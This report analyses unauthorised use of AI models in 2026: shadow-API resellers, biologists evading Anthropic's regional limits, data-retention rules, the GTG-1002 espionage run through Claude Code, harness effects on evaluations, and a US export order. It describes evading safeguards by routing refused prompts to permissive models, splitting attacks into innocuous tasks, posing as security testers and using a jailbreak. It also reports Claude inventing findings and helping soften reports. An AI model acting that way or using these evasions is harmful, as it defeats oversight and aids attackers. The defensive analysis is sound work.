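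There are signs of this rerouting. Most of the 5,380 accounts that relayed requests for Moonshot appeared to be in Singapore or Japan. Singapore also had the highest use of Claude per person in the world in April 2026, but this is weaker evidence because the country is a wealthy business centre where many people would use Claude anyway.

The low prices are the main reason to doubt that bans alone explain the demand for shadow APIs. If a ban were lifted, a Chinese programmer could buy Claude at full price, but shadow APIs could still offer a 90% discount by using shared subscriptions and stolen keys. Shadow APIs also sell DeepSeek's models, which Chinese customers can buy directly. Service E charged five times DeepSeek's own price for them, so some customers seem willing to pay more to get every model in one place.

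A ban can also be useful even if it doesn't stop everyone. People who buy from resellers accept unreliable answers, sudden closures and loss of privacy, and a company with valuable code may decide not to take the risk. Open access would not stop copying either, as Alibaba's use of OpenAI's models suggests. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) argues that the US government already has the means to pursue resellers. A successful case against one reseller would still leave its suppliers in business.

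The bans probably do the most harm by pushing away customers who would pay the full price and identify themselves. Zhang and colleagues suggest serving some of them through cheaper academic access, sponsored research, or co-authors in permitted countries who run the tests. These options would suit the researchers in their audit better than the wider market of programmers and companies.

China's rules limit how much American developers could change. AI services there must register with the government and pass a security assessment, though small resellers usually skip these steps without penalty. The Ministry of State Security has warned people against unofficial access to models such as Fable, according to TechRadar's *The great AI Irony*. Even if Anthropic allowed sales in China, it would need the Chinese government's permission to offer Claude there openly.

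## Covert biology research on Claude and the limits of monitoring

Some scientists reach Claude through unofficial services. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases of biologists getting around its regional limits to do dual-use research, which could lead to a medicine or vaccine but could also help someone make a weapon. Anthropic did not accuse any of them of intending harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries, partly because it was unsure of their aims, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

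### A platform for scientists in unsupported regions

In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. This combination worried Anthropic enough to investigate, even though the classifier had blocked every related exchange.

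Anthropic found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models. Many were virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. The platform evaded Anthropic's regional limits by using servers in the United States. It also used a service with zero data retention, so nobody could read the scientists' prompts or Claude's answers afterwards. Anthropic has not named that service.

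Anthropic says the grant request would normally have gone through this platform, which suggests that it reached Claude another way. The platform's developers also used Claude for their own work, through resellers and fake accounts outside the zero-retention service. These lapses probably explain how Anthropic learned so much. If all of this activity had gone through the zero-retention service, a classifier could still have blocked the grant request, but investigators would have had little to read.

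Anthropic banned the accounts in May, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and told the authorities and the other affected AI companies. The operator returned within days, and within weeks it was developing the platform on ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. The scientists still reached Claude through partners that kept no records.

The developers had already built a way to send requests to a competitor's model when Claude refused them. After the bans, they changed the platform to send biology questions straight to more permissive models. They checked the change with prompts that Claude normally rejects, and the test failed if any of them reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the developers described it as a fix for a model that refused too often. Many honest companies want the same fix, so it was hard to tell the purpose from the code alone.

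The virus research also continued. Claude helped edit the written results, which described the work in less alarming terms than the grant application had. Anthropic infers from these results that the project was no longer just a funding proposal.

### The reseller's account and the 30-day search

Another grant application led Anthropic to the reseller's account mentioned earlier, which had more than a dozen unrelated customers. Someone had created the account with a random email address shortly before using it. Its logins came through proxies also used by a group of accounts Anthropic had already banned. Its customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days.

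One of them used Claude Opus 5 to draft the whole application for a state-associated infectious disease laboratory in about an hour. Claude supplied the main hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. The classifiers did not intervene, because the stated aim was to make a virus less harmful.

Classifiers were more effective against a scientist who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. They blocked the work on the stronger models, so the scientist did all of it on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic considers incapable of expert biology. Anthropic estimates that Claude's help was mainly clerical.

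Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential. The true number could be higher, since the search found only projects whose users Anthropic could connect to such an institution. The findings show that scientists at these institutions routinely get past the company's regional limits, though Anthropic does not present any of this as evidence of an imminent biological threat.

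### Content, identity and history

To recognise cases like these, a developer needs to know what people are asking, who they are, and what they asked before. The blocked request suggested risky research that might still have been legitimate. The institution's identity made the request more worrying, and the history of related accounts revealed the platform.

History also exposes people who keep trying until a safeguard fails. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of someone who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt. Suppose each variation has a 1% chance of getting through, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is:

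`1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%`

If one attacker makes 300 requests, a classifier that judges each one separately would block about 297 and still let the attacker succeed. A system that could compare the requests would detect that they all came from the same person.

Each of the platform's methods hides something different from the developer:

| Method | Content | Identity | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention | Classifiers can screen it, but nobody can read it later | The provider still knows the account holder | The text is gone, though classifier scores may remain |
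| Access through a reseller | The developer can read it | The developer sees only the reseller's account | Different customers' requests are mixed together |
| Sending refused requests to another company's model | Each company sees only what it receives | Each company sees its own account holder | The record is split between companies |

A provider that stores no text can still keep some history in classifier scores. In April 2026, AWS stored no prompts or answers on Bedrock and let no person read them, but its automated systems used the scores to look for repeated violations. Such a system could detect 297 refusals from one account, but it would probably miss a long project in which each request seemed acceptable.

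Keeping records for longer would not reveal a reseller's customers. It also would not help when a platform sends refused requests to another company, because the companies then have to share information with each other. Anthropic did this only after it had discovered the platform.

### What the cloud platforms now record

Since the May investigation, Anthropic and the cloud companies have introduced more record-keeping for the strongest models. The table draws on current documentation from AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in the first row, is a new Anthropic scheme that lets customers store the records themselves.

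| Service and models | What it keeps | Who may review it | Who can opt out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock: Claude Fable | All prompts and answers, up to 30 days | Automated systems and Amazon staff | Customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, until 31 December 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock: OpenAI's closed models | Flagged exchanges, up to 30 days | Automated systems | Eligible customers, on request |
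| Google Cloud: Claude Fable and Mythos; GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna | All prompts and answers, up to 30 days | Automated systems run by Google and the developer; Google staff | Projects the developer approves, for some models |
| Google Cloud: most Gemini models | Suspicious prompts, up to 90 days | Google staff | Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, who are exempt by default |
| Microsoft Foundry: OpenAI's models | A sample of exchanges, after signs of abuse | Automated systems, then Microsoft staff if needed | Customers Microsoft approves |
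| Microsoft Foundry and Anthropic's own API: Claude Fable | All prompts and answers, at least 30 days | Automated systems, then approved Anthropic reviewers | Eligible customers, temporarily |
| OpenAI's own API | Depends on the customer's settings | Automated systems; no OpenAI staff under zero data retention | Qualifying organisations |

Anthropic's rule applies across platforms, but the reviewer changes. On Anthropic's own API, a small group of approved employees can read flagged conversations, and a log they cannot alter records each time they do. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* reports that flagged material can stay in storage for up to two years. On Bedrock, Amazon's staff review flagged conversations instead.

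The arrangement on Google Cloud is less clear. Google's documentation requires customers to let Google share data from Fable 5 with Anthropic, but Anthropic tells customers that the records stay in Google's cloud. Both may be true if Anthropic's automated tools examine the records there.

Even when Microsoft exempts a customer from storage and human review, AI models may still check prompts and answers as they pass through. Microsoft warns that the exemption can make its abuse detection less accurate.

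A service with "zero" data retention may also still store data unless the customer changes other settings. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* tells customers to turn off several features first. For example, Gemini models normally keep some data for up to 24 hours to answer faster. Google's Deep Research agent stores its sessions for seven days, and customers can delete them early but cannot turn the storage off.

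The biggest gap in the new rules is the models they leave out. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists only versions of Fable and Mythos, and none of the biology cases involved either. Opus 5 drafted a full grant application in an hour, yet eligible customers can still use it with zero data retention. Verdict reports that Foundry customers can choose zero data retention for Claude when their work is especially sensitive. They need a separate subscription only if they also want Fable. The rules may prevent worse misuse of stronger models, but they leave open the kind of channel the scientists' platform used.

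### Why customers want no records

Many organisations must keep other people's information confidential. A law firm holds privileged documents, a bank knows about deals before they are public, and a drug company receives reports of patients' side effects. Companies told Anthropic that strict rules govern who may see such material, and that any human reviewer therefore has to be one of their own employees. Some of Microsoft's customers believe they have no right to let Microsoft store and read their prompts.

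Data-protection rules and contracts add to the difficulty, because a company that lets a new supplier hold personal data may have to notify its customers and rewrite its agreements with them. Where the data is processed also matters, particularly in Europe. In July 2026, Foundry had no option to keep Claude's processing within Europe. InfoQ (2026) quoted a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, barred staff from using Anthropic's models on Foundry because of how the service handled data.

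Companies also want to protect their trade secrets, and scientists their unpublished results. Anthropic's report gives them some reason to worry, because it describes how researchers reveal secrets to Claude by accident and argues that governments could use such information to prepare for biological threats. That may be a good use of records from a covert weapons programme, but a company's investigators, and perhaps a government, could also read the unpublished discovery of an honest scientist whose work looks similar.

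OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that checking exchanges separately misses some serious risks, but proposes a different remedy from Anthropic's 30-day rule. OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, looks for patterns across related exchanges while the text stays on the customer's machines or in storage that only the customer can unlock. OpenAI learns the type and severity of a suspected violation, but its staff cannot read the text. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts this system with Anthropic's policy.

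OpenAI announced the system in August and planned to start introducing it in September, along with a technical paper. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that until the paper appeared, nobody outside OpenAI could check the claim that the system finds patterns without anyone at the company reading the text. As the one exception to its promise of zero retention, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report them.

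Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's position in September, when it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards after consulting more than 100 customers. Its automated systems still look for misuse over time, but customers can keep the records in their own cloud accounts, and the customers' staff investigate anything the systems flag.

This should work well for a bank worried about a stolen password or an out-of-control agent. It would do little against a customer that was itself evading the rules, because that customer would be investigating itself. Private Safety Processing handles this case better because OpenAI also receives a warning and can suspend the account, though it would have to act without seeing the evidence.

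Both schemes therefore depend on choosing trustworthy customers in advance, which is harder when customers reach Claude through intermediaries. Anthropic allows certain products built on Claude to offer zero data retention on Fable to their own eligible business customers, under agreed terms. The scientists' platform had reached Claude through partners with zero data retention, so the schemes also rely heavily on how carefully such companies check who their customers are.

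### Whether a classifier can judge intent

Anthropic concludes from the biology cases that in dual-use research "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm". A vaccine researcher and a weapons researcher may send identical requests, and a classifier based only on the text must either block both or allow both. Telling them apart requires information from outside the request, such as the sender's identity or earlier behaviour.

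Anthropic's other cases support this. Two researchers worked on substances with both medical and harmful uses, and the biology classifier blocked little of their work, because Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from making known weapons. One of the two asked Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague. A stricter classifier might have blocked more of this work, but it would also have blocked people developing medicines.

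Anthropic argues from this that developers can safely offer the most advanced biological abilities only through verified-user programmes, which give approved people or organisations abilities withheld from everyone else. This is harder to defend, because verification establishes who someone is and where they work, not what they intend. Several of the scientists in the report seem to have had real positions and state funding. An identity check would have excluded them because of their country or institution, but a scientist with the same plans at an approved university might have passed.

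Anthropic's own historical example, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme Biopreparat, shows the limits of checking individuals. Biopreparat employed thousands of scientists, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research. They could have described their work honestly and passed an interview. Verification might still have helped by linking them to the same employer, but only if someone had kept enough records to compare their work.

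The evidence for such programmes is also limited. Anthropic chose its five cases as illustrations and withheld the details that outsiders would need to check them. It has not published a comparison of misuse with and without verification. Its classifiers also achieved more than the argument implies, since one exposed the platform and others kept a risky project on weak models. The cases better support using classifiers and verification together, which Anthropic ultimately recommends.

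### What verification costs scientists

A verified-user programme can help the scientists it accepts. Approved biology researchers can use Mythos 5, while everyone else still faces Fable's restrictions on biology questions. In *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya reports that in its own tests, Fable's safeguards against hacking stopped security professionals from doing routine work that would not help an attacker. Biologists could easily have the same problem, although the firm did not test that.

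The burden would fall most heavily on people without a well-known institution to vouch for them, such as independent researchers and staff at small companies. Scientists in unsupported countries could not join at all, even though most of the projects Anthropic found in its 30-day search were ordinary civilian science. Some of these scientists will probably turn to resellers instead.

Verified users may also have to give up more privacy than other customers. On Google Cloud, security professionals can join Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program to use Claude for work that is otherwise restricted. Google logs all their exchanges with recent Opus and Sonnet models for up to 30 days. This rule does not apply to other customers of the same models, and Google Cloud turns off prompt logging for other companies' models by default.

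### OpenAI's trusted-access programmes

OpenAI reserves its life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, for approved organisations. In May 2026, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* that it would expand access to US government partners and to vetted developers working on biological defence. By September, eligible organisations around the world could apply, according to an update to *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026).

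In October, OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* introduced sponsored access for eligible university laboratories. Someone applies for the whole laboratory, which should mean less paperwork for each scientist but also means that OpenAI relies on the laboratory to supervise its members. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists separate biological and chemical safeguards alongside trust-based access, so OpenAI does not rely on approval alone.

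OpenAI uses levels of access for cybersecurity instead of a single approved list. According to the blogger ice-ice-bear (2026), anyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, while verified defenders got fewer refusals when they analysed malicious software or checked fixes. A more permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was for people authorised to test a system by attacking it. A similar arrangement in biology would let most scientists work without applying and save the closest checks for the riskiest requests.

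None of these programmes would necessarily have stopped the scientists' platform, which relied on general-purpose models rather than a specialised one. A covert user has little reason to seek approval if a general model already answers most dual-use questions. Refusing those questions would deprive honest scientists outside the programmes of a useful tool, and a platform like this one could still send the questions to a competitor's model that answers them.

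## The espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into other organisations' computers, whereas the copiers and scientists in the earlier cases mostly wanted Claude's answers. According to *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, ran the attacks through Claude Code, the company's harness for programmers.

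### How the group used Claude

The group built software around Claude Code that ran most of an attack automatically. Claude divided each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and separate copies of Claude carried them out. The software recorded progress, combined the results and moved the attack from one stage to the next. It could resume an attack days later without anyone reconstructing what had happened.

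Most of the tools were ordinary open-source programs for testing network security. The group connected them to Claude through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to other software. The group put most of its technical work into these connections rather than into new malware.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests, so the operators falsely claimed to work for legitimate security companies and to be testing defences.

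People chose the targets and approved a few important steps, including moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, using stolen passwords, and choosing which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and using it to enter a network, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, while the person spent five to twenty minutes.

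Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

Claude also made mistakes that slowed the group down. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything it claimed to have found, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

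Over ten days, Anthropic banned the group's accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. By then the group had probably given other teams its access to some networks, and banning its accounts could not reverse that.

### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Security researchers criticised the report for providing little technical evidence. Investigators who expose a hacking campaign usually publish network addresses, domain names or samples of malicious code so others can search their systems for the same intruder. Anthropic published none of these for GTG-1002. It also named no victims and did not explain how it traced the campaign to the Chinese state.

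Anthropic did share information with the affected organisations, the authorities and industry partners, who could check more of it than the public could. Because the group relied on common tools, there was also less distinctive malware to publish. Neither point explains why Anthropic left out the network addresses.

Critics also doubted that Claude had worked as independently as Anthropic claimed. Anthropic's main evidence is that the group, at its peak, sent thousands of requests, several per second, which no person could do by hand. This proves that software sent the requests, but a simple script working through a fixed list would be just as fast. The peak may also have been short, since 5,000 requests at three a second would take less than half an hour.

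Anthropic also points out that much more data went into Claude than came out as text, and concludes that Claude was analysing stolen information rather than writing explanations for people. That is possible, but ordinary programming with an agent produces a similar imbalance.

The 80 to 90% figure is hard to judge because Anthropic does not say whether it counted time, tasks or requests. In its two timed examples, the person's work took up at most about 14% of the total time, which fits the estimate. But those examples leave out the time people had to spend building the software before Claude could attack anything.

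Anthropic has a commercial interest in the story, since it recommends AI to security teams and says its own investigators used Claude extensively on this case. But a company trying to exaggerate its model's abilities would have little reason to disclose that the model invented findings.

Independent tests make the general claim more plausible. Woodward and Rogoyski cite results that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 from a simulated attack on a company. The best public models completed more than half of the attack, at about £65 per full attempt. The best early-2026 model completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model from 18 months earlier, but no model finished. These results fit Anthropic's description of a model that does most of the steps and still needs people, though they cannot confirm its percentage. British and American tests of Kimi K3 found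 that by July 2026 the strongest closed models could finish a different simulated attack in most attempts, so doubts about whether a model could do this kind of work at all are out of date.

### Why tools increase exposure

Someone who asks a chatbot how to break into a network gets text, which they still have to understand before typing the commands, working out why some fail and asking again. A harness does all of this, so the user ends up with a map of the network or a copy of a database. In a case Anthropic identified in June 2025, people still directed the intrusion closely. Three months later, GTG-1002's operators could leave Claude working for hours.

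Tools therefore make unauthorised access more valuable. Someone who buys a stolen key, for example, can use the model to attempt many jobs at once as well as get advice. GTG-1002's tools ran on the group's own computers, so Anthropic could stop an attack only by recognising it and then refusing to send the next answer.

### How splitting tasks hides an attack

Each task that GTG-1002 gave Claude looked legitimate on its own. A security tester and an attacker may ask for exactly the same scan, but only the tester has the network owner's permission, and a user can claim permission without proving it. Biology classifiers have the same problem.

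The copying campaigns were easier to recognise in one respect, because their requests often resembled each other. A system that looks for repeated prompts would miss an intrusion, because each task differs from the last. To detect one, the developer has to notice that the tasks form a sequence.

A simplified calculation shows how much this can help. Suppose that one in every 1,000 accounts doing security work belongs to an attacker, and that each task is twice as likely to come from an attacker as from an honest tester. After n tasks, the odds that the account belongs to an attacker are:

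`2ⁿ : 999`

After one task, the chance that the account belongs to an attacker is 0.2%, so blocking it would almost certainly hurt an honest customer. After ten tasks, the chance is about 50%. But if the attacker sends the ten tasks from ten unconnected accounts, the chance for each account stays at 0.2%.

Telling the two apart is harder in practice because an honest security test follows much the same sequence as an attack. If the tasks are equally likely to come from either, looking at them together doesn't help. The choice of targets may be a better clue, since few honest testers would work on banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries at once. Anthropic says only that the attack's sustained nature eventually triggered detection.

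Once Anthropic looked at the exchanges, it could see the instructions given to Claude and much of what the tools found, but not what the operators did between requests or what happened to the stolen data afterwards. A harness can also remove revealing details, such as a target's name, from results before sending them to the model. If a provider keeps no records, as on the biology platform, investigators cannot even reconstruct what the model did.

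Attackers can also divide the work between several companies' models. According to Anthropic, a French-speaking hacktivist used a system in spring 2026 in which agents checked findings from different AI models. Each developer sees only the tasks sent to its own model. After the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic improved its classifiers for detecting hacking and began building systems to detect autonomous attacks early, but those systems cannot monitor a competitor's traffic.

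### How much a harness adds to a model

The best measurements of how much a harness contributes come from puzzle games. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the nonprofit ARC Prize, puts a model into unfamiliar games without instructions. The model must work out the rules and the goal, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people.

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

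ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two setups, which ARC Prize also used for the previous version in September. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. Anthropic's thinking blocks and compaction tool do similar jobs for Claude.

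OpenAI had noticed the importance of these settings when an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages when the conversation became too long. Correcting both problems nearly tripled the score and cut the model's output to about a sixth.

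Outside developers can make similar improvements. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reports in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* that its software raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. The company was testing its own product, so this is weaker evidence than ARC Prize's tests.

| Model | Standard setup | Improved setup | Who tested the improved setup |
|---|---|---|---|
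| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% | OpenAI, on the public games |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 99.95% | Strands Agents |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | ARC Prize |

The model still matters. Sol had scored 7.8% on ARC Prize's own test in the standard setup, and moving to GPT-6 Astra with the same harness added about 55 percentage points. Changing the harness then added another 37. Sol reached only 38.3% even with its reasoning preserved, so better settings did not make up for a weaker model in that case.

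A better harness can also be cheaper. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817 in the adapted setup and $26,098 in the standard one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the adapted version still scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none. That is 34 points more than the standard version scored at maximum effort.

These differences can mislead people who compare models. TNW found that many reports, including its own, had compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that the harnesses were different. Even ARC Prize's *Results* table lists GPT-6.2 at 100% with no column for the setup.

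A harness may help less with hacking than with puzzle games, but both require a model to remember what it has tried and change its plan when something fails. GTG-1002's software provided that kind of memory by saving Claude's progress between sessions.

### What this means for tests before release

Developers test a model before release partly to decide how strong its safeguards need to be. Suppose a developer adds stricter safeguards to any model that scores 80% or more on a test of dangerous ability. If a model scored 70.3% with a basic harness and 100% with a better one, the testers' choice of harness would determine whether the developer added those safeguards. A low score is therefore reassuring only if the testers tried hard to raise it.

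A safety test should include harnesses made for the dangerous task, because attackers are free to use them. GTG-1002 built its software specifically for breaking into networks. Excluding such harnesses makes sense when the goal is to compare models. ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet rejects harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepts general settings that every API customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

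Testers also need to split tasks the way attackers do. A model that always refuses to break into a company may still carry out every step if someone presents the steps separately as routine security work. A test that uses only openly harmful requests would miss this weakness.

No developer can try every harness, and people will build better ones after release. A pre-release score is best treated as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, and developers should repeat the test when harnesses improve. A closed model has an advantage because its developer can still strengthen the classifiers or restrict access if a new harness makes it more dangerous than the tests suggested.

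### How the method spread in 2026

By September 2026, every type of attacker that Anthropic had investigated was using GTG-1002's methods. Publicly available attack frameworks now reproduce much of the software that the group had to build. Anthropic's cases show how varied the attackers have become, but they can't be used to estimate how common such attacks are, because Anthropic chose them for being notable.

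Its most detailed example is GTG-20006, which it links to Russian state espionage. At least one operator spoke Russian, and the group's activity matched public reporting on the Russian hacking group Midnight Blizzard. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was especially interested in military drones. It stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out the system's design. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

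GTG-20006 used AI at every stage, from choosing targets to organising hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Its agents tested its malware against security products and, if it was detected, changed and retested it until it escaped detection. The operators stepped in mainly to adjust the saved instructions that guided Claude Code.

When a security company learns to recognise a piece of malware, the attacker normally has to spend time and money replacing it. Anthropic argues that, "at least in theory", AI shifts the burden back to defenders, because a capable attacker could now replace malware faster than they can identify it. The argument applies mainly to products that look for known malicious code. Defenders who watch for unusual behaviour, such as an account suddenly exporting a whole mailbox, may still notice the intrusion.

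The evidence for GTG-20006 is better than it was for GTG-1002. Anthropic named the group's malware and published technical indicators that other investigators can look for. Microsoft had described one of the group's methods in July, using hotel Wi-Fi to reach guests' devices. That supports Anthropic's account of the attacks, although only Anthropic could see how much of the work Claude did.

Criminals adopted the same approach. Suspected members of ShinyHunters, the data-theft group, broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They then copied more than 2,100 login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, using AI agents for nearly all the work. In another attack, they used one stolen token to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

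Small groups and individuals also ran campaigns that would once have needed a team. Two undergraduates at a university in Hunan belonged to a group that targeted about 50 organisations and had Claude search for unknown flaws in security products around the clock. One of the group's automated searches found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. The French-speaking hacktivist, working alone with stolen keys, took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, including people's political opinions.

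CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says investigators have long treated a sophisticated attack as a sign that a government was behind it. The 2026 cases make that assumption unsafe. They also only partly support Woodward and Rogoyski's conclusion that AI exploits existing gaps, such as default passwords and outdated software, but does not yet create access where security is sound. Many of the 2026 attackers did start with stolen passwords or exposed keys, and good basic security would have prevented many of these intrusions. But it might not have stopped the hacktivist from getting into at least four websites through a previously undocumented flaw, using an attack that Claude helped to develop.

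The attackers in the hacking cases used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. None used Fable or Mythos, which are more capable and which Anthropic protects more strictly. Anthropic says its safeguards make Fable and Mythos much less useful for attacks, and this is probably part of the reason. But the cases date from December 2025 to August 2026, when Fable was on sale for only about a quarter of the time and Mythos was never on general sale.

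Some attackers wanted stronger models. A Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020 attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released. Every attempt failed. Restricting the newest model worked in that case, but the same criminal was already running attacks on models available to ordinary customers. When the US government acted on its fears about AI hacking in June 2026, it restricted only Fable and Mythos.

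## The June 2026 US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department told the company to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to either model. Anthropic could not quickly tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut both models off for everyone. The department relied on export controls, which govern what goods, software and technology may leave the country. It had never enforced them against the use of an AI model. It lifted the controls after 18 days, and no court decided whether answering a foreign customer's request counts as exporting the model.

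### The order and its withdrawal

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump issues an executive order on voluntary cooperation between AI developers and the government |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires licences for both models, and Anthropic shuts them off worldwide |
| 23 June | Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sues the government |
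| 26 June | The department exempts certain US organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department ends the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 to users worldwide |

In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to supply Fable 5 or Mythos 5 "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, wherever that person was, as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model, a source familiar with the company said in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed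 on sale.

Two weeks later, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The exemption covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Lutnick cited "significant progress" in daily talks with the company but did not mention Fable.

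Mythos became available again before Fable, even though they are the same underlying model and Fable has the stronger safeguards. This was probably because the government could list the organisations using Mythos, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable.

### Amazon's report and Anthropic's objections

The letter followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says the technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a codebase and fix its flaws.

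Anthropic disputed how much this mattered. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight other models tested could write the same exploit, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. If so, keeping Fable from foreigners would not have kept this particular ability from them. Anthropic also argued that if every developer had to withdraw a model over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop, because no company can prevent jailbreaks completely.

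The government took the report much more seriously. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. His account appears in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, an analysis for Lawfare (Rozenshtein, 2026). But Fortune's source said nobody had told Anthropic of a national security threat beforehand. Both accounts may be partly right. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had discussed the jailbreak with senior officials in several calls, and they could have asked for a fix without describing the jailbreak as a security threat.

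Anthropic's tests show what the jailbreak had produced so far. The government could reasonably worry about what a better jailbreak would produce, since Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. But outside testers had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards with Anthropic's teams, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities at once.

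Officials may also have been concerned about who was using Mythos. Semafor reported that they thought Anthropic had given it to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Anthropic told another publication that the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations. But iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported that the letter warned the models could reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. That warning fits a concern about Mythos's users better than a concern about a fault in Fable's safeguards.

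Anthropic got Fable back on sale partly by training a new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks.

It also proposed a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft has four criteria:

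- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone else could find it

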